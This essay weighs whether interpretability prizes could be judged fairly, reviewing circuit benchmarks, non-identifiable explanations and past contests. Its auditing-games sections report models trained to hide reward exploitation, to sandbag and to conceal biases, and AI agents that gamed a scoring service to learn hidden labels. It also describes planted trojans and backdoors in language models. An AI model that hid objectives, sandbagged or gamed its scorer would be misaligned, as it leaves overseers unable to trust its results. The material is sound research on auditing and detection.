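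Suppose "Mary" leads by 4.0 in the full network's output, and overwriting everything cuts this lead to 0.5. With only the circuit intact, the lead is 3.3. The score is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80, so the circuit recovers 80% of the lead lost to overwriting.

The score can exceed 1. Some parts of a network push towards the wrong answer, and if overwriting them raises the lead to 4.7, the circuit scores 1.2. This is fine for someone who wants to find the parts that help, but an explanation of the network should reproduce its weaknesses too. Size also matters, since the whole network scores exactly 1 and explains nothing. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure how far the score is from 1 across circuits of different sizes:

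distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk,

where f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a fraction k of the connections. In practice they use ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. A perfect method has a distance of zero.

The tests covered four tasks and four language models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1-8B. Random circuits had a distance of about 0.7, where 0 is perfect. On the apple sentences, the best method for each model had a distance of 0.03 or less. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, the lowest distance was 0.18. The method that did best overall uses gradients to estimate the effect of overwriting each connection. Gradients measure how quickly the output changes as an activation changes.

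Overwriting the connections one at a time gives the exact effect of each but takes far longer. On the apple sentences in GPT-2, this method had the best result, a distance of 0.02. On the planted circuit it scored 0.28, the worst of any method and well below the random rankings. Mueller and colleagues had run it on fewer examples because it was slow, and it can also miss connections that matter only in combination. A prize contest would have ranked this method first or last depending on which of the two tests it used.

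All these scores come from a finite set of test inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used software that proves facts about neural networks to find circuits in some image-recognition networks. Each circuit's output provably stays within a distance δ of the full network's output for every input within a distance ε of the test images. Circuits that researchers had checked only on samples stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the image. A prize that required such a proof would need little judging, but the method has so far worked only on networks much smaller and simpler than a modern language model.

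A contest might also reward small circuits, since they are easier to understand, but "smallest" is ambiguous. Suppose a network outputs x₂, and somebody proposes a circuit with three parts that compute x₂, x₁ and x₁ again. The circuit combines them by exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, so the two copies of x₁ cancel out. Removing any single part breaks the circuit, so it looks as small as possible. But removing both copies of x₁ together leaves a one-part circuit that still outputs x₂. Hadad and colleagues define four grades of minimality for such cases, and the stricter ones take more computing to establish.

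A high faithfulness score shows that the named parts are enough to produce the behaviour on the inputs tested, but a list of 500 connections could score 0.95 without any explanation of what they compute. The benchmark's other half tests claims about what particular activations represent. For example, someone might claim to have found where a model stores the carried 1 when it adds 17 and 25. The experimenters run the model on 30 + 47, which has no carry, and copy the activations at that location into the run on 17 + 25. If the claim is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42.

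No method did well on this problem. The best one gave the expected answer 65% of the time at the best layer of Llama 3.1-8B, which Mueller and colleagues call a faint sign of success, and results for Google's Gemma 2 were at chance. The models may not use a carried 1 at all, or they may store it in a form these methods can't detect. Across the tasks, features from sparse autoencoders, which are meant to improve on neurons, were no better than neurons. A funder should want tests that can reveal such failures.

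The benchmark has public leaderboards with a private set of test questions. By November 2025, researchers in an open competition had improved on the original results in both halves of the benchmark, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects helped in the half on circuits.

Passing an overwriting test can still mislead, for reasons that "When the checks pass and the explanation is wrong" takes up.

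### Predicting what the network will do

If understanding a network means being able to predict its behaviour, as Sharkey and colleagues propose, the natural test is to hide some of its outputs and see whether an explanation helps people predict them. But people can often predict a model's behaviour without looking inside it, by studying its past answers or asking it for its reasons. A fair test therefore has to measure how much an explanation of the network's internals improves on those predictions.

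Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test around this problem in *Pando*. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from a list of ten facts. Each model followed its own hidden rule based on one to four of those facts. Some models also learned to state their true rule when asked, some learned to state a false one, and the rest learned no explanation. A separate AI saw ten of a model's decisions, together with the output of one tool, and proposed a rule. Another AI used that rule to predict the model's other 90 decisions, and the table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

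| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching, a gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model's explanations of itself are honest, asking it works best. When they are missing or misleading, the best white-box method adds about four or five points, and the other two in the table give no reliable improvement. Gradient methods seem to help because they detect which facts affect the decision, while the others mostly detect which facts appear in the input, whether or not the model uses them.

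Zhong and colleagues also prove that a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information its output provides about the decision beyond what the predictor already has, measured in nats (a unit like the bit). A tool that provides 0.02 nats can add at most 10 percentage points. The proof also shows that if a contest lets entrants question the model more than the baseline can, they may win the prize by asking good questions, without providing any interpretability.

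This test would make a convenient prize problem because a computer can generate new rules and mark the answers. Zhong and colleagues gave an AI agent about a day and $600 to improve on the existing tools. The agent tried 78 variants and beat relevance patching by a point or two but found no new source of information.

Planted rules may be unlike anything a model learns by itself. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, theyested Google's Gemma 3 on a short function that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 attempts, the model said that randomNum(10, 2) would return a number between 2 and 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. The names of the function's inputs had apparently misled it, since it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts after an AI investigator changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

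The team built a test from thousands of such cases. Another AI read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, it could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually included both the wording that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The tool that describes activations in plain English gave an explicit cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

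This test is strict in one respect, because the tools could only read activations and not change them, which rules out the overwriting methods described above. Anyone can also answer the quiz without a tool, by making the edit and running the model again. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a test can't avoid this, because interpretability is most useful where nothing else can check the answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently recognised a test, and nobody can score a tool in those cases. They argue that tools therefore have to be shown to work on questions with known answers before people can trust them on the others.

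An explanation that passes a prediction test contains usable information about what the network does. The network may still work differently from how the explanation describes, because two quite different mechanisms can give the same answers.

### Auditing games

Auditing games come closest to the problem that worries Yudkowsky. One team trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and another team tries to find it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its developers reward it, and to conceal this. Three of four human teams discovered the objective.

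People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI auditors, which can start afresh each time. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Success depended on interpretability tools and a search through the training data. But Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agents, so these rates may overstate the agents' ability.

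That game had no innocent models, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one that did. A team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning that they hid their abilities on certain tests. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours and classified one of the five models correctly, whereas calling every model honest would have got three right. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models.

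The auditors' methods included probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations for signs of deception. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered them. In a second round, with up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, the auditors got two of five right. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too. The game shows why a contest needs decoys. Without them, a team that suspects every model looks successful.

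Auditors do much better when a model doesn't conceal its sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had one person and an AI agent examine models at Anthropic. The pair identified all three models that openly sabotaged the company's work and flagged neither of two harmless ones.

Five models are too few to compare tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour had four versions, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, which counted as a success if any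 guess was right.

The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool uses another AI to write many different openings, which the model continues as plain text outside the usual chat format, and it doesn't look inside the model. White-box tools, which look inside the model, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. They lowered it by three or four percentage points on the models trained more strongly against confessing.

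Sparse autoencoders did help with one hidden behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. In the easiest version, the auditor found the bias once in 16 attempts with chat alone and eight times with the autoencoder, whose features pointed towards AI policy. But the auditor found it 15 times with each of two tools that only varied the prompts. A prize for winning auditing games might therefore go to whoever writes the best prompts. To reward interpretability, a funder would have to measure how much access to the model's internals helped, as in the prediction tests.

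Two months later, *Introspection Adapters* (2026) described a small set of extra weights that gets a model to report behaviours it has learned. This method beat every earlier one on AuditBench. By July, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) had tested it on seven other hidden behaviours. Its success ranged from nearly perfect to zero, depending on the behaviour and how the experimenters had trained the model. If a prize had gone to the leading method in April, the funder would have paid for one that sometimes fails completely.

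The record of planted behaviours used to score auditors can also be wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues found that each of their Llama models showed its planted behaviour more than the original model did. But *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter standard to 13 AuditBench models, and only seven met it. Each had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts chosen to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model, Qwen3-14B. An auditor who finds little in one of the other six may be right but would still be marked wrong.

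Finally, planted behaviours may be too easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training often leaves concepts active in a model that the conversation doesn't explain, so an auditor can look for those. In natural cases like the random-number mistake, the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt. This may be why the same kinds of tools helped in earlier auditing games but failed on Karvonen and colleagues' quiz. Winning a game shows that auditors can find a planted behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that they would find one that arose by itself. If they find nothing in a real model, nobody can tell whether there was anything to find.

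### Why other alignment results may be harder to check

Despite these problems, interpretability could be a good subject for prizes if the alternatives are worse. If someone claims that 200 particular connections complete the apple sentence in Llama 3.1-8B, a sceptic can download the model and test the claim the same day. Nobody can yet run the decisive test of a claim that a training method will keep an AI honest once it is much more capable than its makers, because no such AI exists. If one did, a failed test might be catastrophic.

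A capable AI might also behave well because it recognises the test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, studied how well automated tests of coding models pass for real use. Supplying real instructions, tools and code raised the tests' score on their measure of realism from 4.6% to 32.8%. This didn't significantly change how often the models cheated, which is mildly reassuring about those models. But the tests remained fairly easy to tell from real use, and a model that was concealing bad behaviour would have more reason to look for the difference.

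Methods that work on weak models may still fail on strong ones. A weak model may be easy to correct because it can't detect what its trainers are doing or find a way around it, but a more capable model might be able to do both.

These arguments favour interpretability less than they seem to. Interpretability results from older or smaller models may not carry over either. Looking inside a model does help when it is pretending, since experimenters don't have to trust its answers, but the UK auditors' probes failed on the double negatives. Interpretability's remaining advantage is narrower: a claim about how an existing network works is true or false today, whereas most alignment claims that matter are about systems that nobody has built.

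### An alignment problem with a score

Researchers can often replace the real alignment problem with a smaller one that has a score. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, did this for the problem of supervising an AI that is better than its supervisors. A small language model played the humans and judged which of two chatbot replies was better, often wrongly. A stronger model had to learn from these judgments and, ideally, end up as accurate as if it had learned from correct ones. The score has the same form as faithfulness:

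gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct judgments. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 64.6% of the time scores 0.23, and one that is right 79.4% of the time scores 0.97.

In the experiment, two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a best score of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, after about 800 hours of combined work. This cost about $18,000, less than a month's pay for the $300,000-a-year researcher in the earlier example. An alignment problem can therefore be scored as clearly as any in interpretability, and AI agents made rapid progress on this one with no prize on offer.

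The agents also found ways to cheat that the team had not predicted. They could submit answers to the scoring service as often as they liked, so an agent could change a single answer, see whether the score rose, and learn the correct label. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. On a separate set of mathematics problems, an agent found that the most common answer was usually right, which let it ignore the teacher. Human contestants competing for a large prize would have the same incentives to cheat.

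Wen and colleagues then tested whether the honest methods worked elsewhere. The best one also did well on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. They also took a method that had earlier scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using the system Anthropic uses to train its products. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The team suspects that its trial drew out the larger model's own judgments poorly, so the method may not be at fault. A prize for the highest score would still have paid in full for a method that had not yet helped with a production model.

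Later methods generalised better. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, from August 2026, describes agents that tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. They closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect one. The best methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker Claude model closed 65% of the gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

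So scores in other parts of alignment can lead to methods that work on current models, and Yudkowsky's contrast is too sharp if it means only interpretability can have such scores. But these scores measure how a model behaves in tests, which Anthropic acknowledges are only proxies for real misbehaviour. A model that had learned to recognise the tests could score well on all of them.

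## When the checks pass and the explanation is wrong

An explanation can reproduce a network's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about how the network produces it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's methods, gives a small example. A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X. The output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so it always equals X.

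Suppose one contest entrant submits A alone as the circuit, and another submits B alone. The judges check the first entry by overwriting B with 0, and the output still equals X. The second entry passes the same check with A overwritten. Both get a perfect faithfulness score, although they contradict each other and each leaves out half of the mechanism. A rule favouring the smallest circuit would rank both entries above the correct answer, which is larger because it includes both A and B.

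Statisticians call a problem non-identifiable when the available kind of evidence can't single out one answer, no matter how much of it they collect. If such problems are common in neural networks, a contest can pay for a wrong explanation even when the judges make no mistakes and nobody cheats.

### Counting the explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, then tried to explain the network in the two ways researchers usually use.

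The first way starts with a circuit. The researchers tried every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that still computed exclusive-or perfectly with everything else removed. For each one, they listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that was consistent with the activations. This gave 45,543 readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

The second way starts with an algorithm. Exclusive-or can be built from simpler gates in many ways, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched their intermediate steps, even after swapping in activations from a different input. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. Most of the explanations from the two searches are incompatible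 with each other.

Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. The team searched only the sparser circuits, so these are undercounts. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which perform many tasks at once. But in a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

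A funder who offered a prize for explaining the exclusive-or network would have to pay the first person to submit any of these explanations. The next entrant could submit a contradictory explanation that also got a perfect score.

Nobody can search a language model exhaustively, so the evidence there is less direct. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with few parts in common can be faithful to the same behaviour. A large network has so many possible circuits that some very different ones must produce almost the same output. If the network prefers its answer by a clear margin, the small difference in output doesn't change that answer.

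Experiments disagree about how much this matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, so choosing between them might not matter much. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found circuits that weren't interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the small groups of neurons that a researcher would normally report. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. A funder could therefore reduce, but not remove, the problem by choosing behaviours that a model performs confidently.

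### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis tested so many places that some matched by chance, and it did not correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this experiment and applies the idea to neural networks that contain nothing relevant to find.

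An early example involved saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a classifier supposedly relied on. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones. Some popular methods still produced plausible maps, so those maps can't have shown what the classifiers had learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did something similar with sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, made copies with random weights, and trained autoencoders on both. Another language model then described each feature from examples of text that activated it, and tried to recognise which words activated the feature using that description.

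In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones, particularly in the larger models. They performed near chance only in a control where the experimenters gave each word a new random code every time it appeared.

The descriptions of random networks may have been accurate. Most features in those networks responded to a single word or a handful of words. A description such as "the word *river*" can be accurate because even a random network passes on some information about which words it received. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, but the usual score doesn't measure this. A contest that paid for accurately described features would have paid nearly as much for describing an untrained network.

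Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language models intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature direction had to stay within 37 degrees of its random starting direction. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of editing particular facts, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. The restricted autoencoders could still learn something, but their scores hardly differed from the ordinary ones, even though the restriction should have done a lot of damage if the directions matter.

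They also planted 3,200 features in artificial activations, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four leading kinds of autoencoder each reconstructed 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the planted features, and the fourth 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. A contest scored on reconstruction would pay for an autoencoder that missed almost every rare feature, including any that represented a rarely triggered trojan.

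Tests of whole algorithms have a similar weakness. A researcher who claims that a network carries out a certain algorithm needs a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's intermediate values. The map is usually linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They trained flexible maps on language models with random weights and scored 100% on sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. These models couldn't do the task, so the match must have come from the map. A contest that didn't limit the complexity of entrants' maps would reward whoever trained the most powerful one.

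### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

An interpretability method can also create the effect that it appears to discover. Researchers who copy activations from one run into another, as in the test for a carried 1, sometimes copy only the one direction that they think represents a feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong using a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold the numbers (x, 0, x), and the output is

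y = 0 × (first) + 2 × (second) + 1 × (third) = x.

The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries the signal. With an input of 1 the units hold (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5 they hold (5, 0, 5).

Suppose we now copy from the second run into the first, but only along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The runs differ by 4 in the first unit and by 0 in the second, so copying along this direction splits the difference evenly and adds 2 to each, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the signal. But the third unit still holds 1, and the patch changed the output by switching on the second unit, which the network never uses.

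Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same thing in GPT-2, on the apple sentences. When they copied all of one layer's activations from a sentence with the names swapped, the right name's lead grew by 8%. When they copied only a single direction within that layer, which they had trained for the purpose, the lead fell by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the lead fell by only 13.5%.

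They also showed that this kind of patch is nearly equivalent to a common way of editing facts in a model, so an edit can change a fact by altering a layer that doesn't store it. The edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome is easy to verify, but its success is much weaker evidence about where the model stores the fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such pathways as real facts about the network. They point out that the GPT-2 patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, and they count this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a task, so halving the lead is significant even if the answer stays the same.

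Wu and colleagues also applied the removal check to the small network's third unit, which plainly carries the signal. When they removed the part of its direction that can't affect the output, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject a correct explanation. The patch gives 1.8 only if the remaining direction is left at its reduced length. Restoring it to full length, as the definition of a patch requires, gives 5, but the misleading direction also gives 5. Either way, the check can't distinguish the two directions in this network, so a jury couldn't rely on it alone.

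A newer check compares the patch with copying everything. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, start from the odd fact that one trained direction often changes a model's answer more than copying the whole state that contains it. They prove that if someone splits a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole:

effect of the direction + effect of the rest ≈ effect of the whole state.

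In one small language model processing film reviews, a trained direction had three times the effect of the model's whole state, so the rest of the state must have pushed the answer the other way by about twice the whole-state effect. Most of the excess came from the training objective, which kept rewarding a bigger change, and disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the whole-state effect. A contest that ranked entries by the size of their effect would encourage entrants to find exaggerated directions. Reporting the whole-state effect alongside each entry would reveal the exaggeration with little extra work.

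### What a contest could do about it

Judges can guard against dead salmons by running each entrant's method on random copies of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a simple test:

p = (1 + random copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (1 + all random copies).

If none of 100 random copies does as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. This test can change a conclusion. Classifiers reading the activations of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in randomised copies.

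The choice of baseline affects what a test measures. Another experiment tested whether a small Pythia model represents where places are. Its baseline was random copies of the model that kept the trained word embeddings. Those embeddings already contained a good deal of geography, so the test measured only what the later layers added. A funder would have to decide in advance whether geography in the embeddings counts as a discovery, or only what the later layers add.

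Random baselines don't solve non-identifiability, because A alone and B alone each describe something the network really does. The table shows how the explanations of that network fare under other rules.

| Rule | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the network on hidden inputs, with everything else set to 0 | passes | passes | passes |
| Be as small as possible | passes | passes | fails |
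| Predict the output when the judges set A to 1 | passes | fails | passes |
| Predict the output when the judges set B to 1 | fails | passes | passes |
| Match the network whatever values the other parts normally take | fails | fails | passes |

Hidden inputs can expose explanations that fit only the published examples, but they can't help here because both wrong explanations give the correct output for every input. Hidden interventions can help. If the judges set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but someone who thinks only B matters would predict 0. In a large network, though, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the rival explanations, especially if a backup pathway becomes active only in certain contexts.

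The last row is a form of provable guarantee. Besides the proofs about input changes described earlier, Hadad and colleagues can prove that a circuit keeps working for every value the parts outside it could take over a range of inputs. A alone fails this test because B is 1 for some inputs, and using that value in a run where X is 0 changes the output. A proof that covered only the inputs, with B fixed at 0, would have certified the wrong explanation, so a funder needs to know both whether a proof is valid and what it covers.

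A contest could also refuse to pay until an entrant shows that no incompatible explanation passes the same tests. Méloux and colleagues were able to check this by listing every candidate explanation, but that is impossible in a large network. Even when they preferred simpler explanations, more than one remained. The contest would also have to fix the level of detail, since *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) shows that changing it produces different valid interpretations of the same circuit. A more practical rule might reserve part of the prize for anyone who finds a rival explanation that passes the same tests. Entrants would then have a reason to look for rival explanations themselves before submitting.

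Finally, judges could ignore whether an explanation is true and pay for what people can do with it, such as correcting a particular error without causing others. They would still need to compare the results with a baseline. The restricted autoencoders edited facts as well as the ordinary ones did, so a prize for editing would not have shown that the ordinary ones had found better features.

### Whether there has to be one right explanation

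Some researchers think the mistake is demanding a single explanation. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's and get identical predictions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, compare interpretability with biology, where one scientist studies organs and another studies molecules, and neither has the only true account of the animal. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Wu and colleagues likewise accept that one network can implement several algorithms at once.

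This answers part of the problem well. If two circuits give the same predictions for every input and intervention that a funder cares about, the funder can pay for either. It also explains why researchers can find different numbers of features in one model, depending on how finely they divide it, without any of them being wrong.

It doesn't cover all of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted. They deliberately held the purpose and the kind of description fixed, so their explanations don't differ in the way that accounts of organs and molecules do. The explanations conflict over what the same small network computes, or where in the network it does so. Explanations that match on every test so far may also make different predictions about new cases, and a funder worried about AI safety needs those predictions most.

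Stopping a behaviour requires a more complete explanation than predicting it does. Someone who believes that A alone produces the output will predict it correctly for every input, but if they remove A to stop the behaviour, B will still produce it. Researchers have seen this in language models, where other components sometimes compensate for one they have removed. A prize for stopping the behaviour would not need judges to decide which explanation was true, because only an entrant who had dealt with both A and B could win it.

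## The interpretability contests held so far

Most interpretability contests have asked entrants to find something the organisers already know, such as a secret rule or a planted trojan, so that the organisers don't have to judge between rival explanations. Others have ranked entries on a leaderboard or had a jury judge them. Nearly all have been small, and the largest offered $1 million.

### Recovering a secret rule

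In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published two small trained networks and challenged people to work out the rules he had used to label their training data. He thought interpretability researchers usually chose problems they already expected to solve, so he chose the problems himself. To win, a contestant had to write the rule as a short program and explain how the network worked. Casper and Neel Nanda promised to give $750 to charity for the first solution to each network.

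Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both within a few months, starting at a hackathon. One network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper's rule compared each picture with a particular image of a 1. Pictures very similar to it or very different from it went in one class, and the rest went in the other. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, 2023) reports that 48 of the 200 neurons in a late layer detected the 1, 31 detected its photographic negative, and 121 did nothing useful. If this was right, swapping activations between certain pictures should not change the network's answers. When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tried it, 93–94% of the answers stayed the same.

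The other network was a one-layer transformer that classified pairs of whole numbers, which Casper had labelled with a program containing several unrelated conditions. In their follow-up post, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn showed that the network had more or less memorised the shapes that the two classes make on a grid, instead of learning this program. It used two filters and answered 1 when a pair of numbers passed both. This explanation passed a similar swapping test, in which 94% of the answers stayed the same. But Casper had asked for the program, which they argued nobody could feasibly recover from the network. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper recounts that he declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk".

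The pair described themselves as somewhat experienced researchers and spent about 24 working hours on each solution, plus a few days on tests and writing. At the $300,000 a year assumed earlier, 48 hours of one person's time costs about $7,000, so a $1,500 donation can't have been much of an incentive. Several other people tried the challenges and got stuck. Another researcher later returned to the transformer in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2*. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* now offers similar exercises most months, such as working out how a small network counts the different symbols in a list.

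In February 2025, the trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle: the weights of a neural network that output 0 for almost every input. It asked people to work out what the network did. The firm's staff had designed the weights by hand so that the usual technique of working backwards from the output with gradients would fail. According to Jane Street, a university student named Alex solved the puzzle after his roommate had given up.

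Alex saw that the last two layers checked whether a 16-byte number matched a stored one. He spent days simplifying the rest of the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but it was still too complicated for a solver program. Then he noticed that the layer sizes repeated 32 times, and asked ChatGPT which well-known functions have that structure. The network turned out to compute MD5, a standard function that converts text into a 16-byte code and is hard to reverse. The creators had chosen an easy input, two English words, so Alex could find it by trying pairs from a long enough word list.

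Such a puzzle needs no judges, because running the network once confirms the answer. But Alex solved it partly by asking what a person would have built. That question doesn't apply to an ordinary trained network, because nobody designs its weights.

### Finding planted triggers

Casper's next contest was part of the 2024 Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning conference (SaTML). It used an image classifier with 12 known trojans. For example, a smiley-face patch made the classifier label any picture a bullfrog, and a fork in the picture often made it choose the label "cicada". Entrants had to build a method that produced ten pictures or captions hinting at each trojan's trigger. The organisers showed these to 100 contract workers, who chose the trigger from eight options. Random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time, and workers using the best existing method had been right 49% of the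 time. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, offered $4,000 for the best method that beat this record.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the four successful entries. A team from UNIST, a South Korean university, set the new record after adapting one of Casper's methods, which trains an image generator to make patches that fool the classifier.

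All 12 triggers were already public, so entrants could have adjusted their methods until the pictures resembled the known answers. Four secret trojans provided a better test. Entrants could use any method but had only one guess at each trojan, and those who guessed correctly split $1,000 per trojan. Five teams took part and two found all four. Finding all four was worth about $1,117, which would bring the six-person UNIST team's total winnings to roughly $5,100.

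Counting the earlier study, researchers now have methods that help people find every patch trigger and every object trigger. Triggers based on style, such as a picture of a piggy bank taking on the texture of jelly beans, were still hard to find. The third-placed method measures how sensitive a network is to a concept that the user names in words, and *TextCAVs* (2024) later applied it to chest X-rays. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, also cites the contest, but a citation is much weaker evidence of usefulness than an application.

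In February 2026 Jane Street moved to a far larger scale, planting hidden behaviours in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* (zxsimon) reports that this apparently took 20,000 hours of GPU time. Entrants got the weights, a service for questioning the models and reading their activations, and a small warm-up model. About 100 people entered, and about 15 found the warm-up trigger. Three fully solved one of the large models, and nobody solved the other two. The figures for entrants and solutions come from *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026), an entrant's account updated after Jane Street announced the winners.

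The warm-up model responded to the first 15 digits of pi by spelling out the golden ratio in English. One way to discover this was to exaggerate whatever Jane Street had changed:

amplified weights = original + α × (modified − original).

Setting α to 1 gives the modified model. At around 5, the model started reciting the golden ratio without the trigger, and at 10 it produced gibberish.

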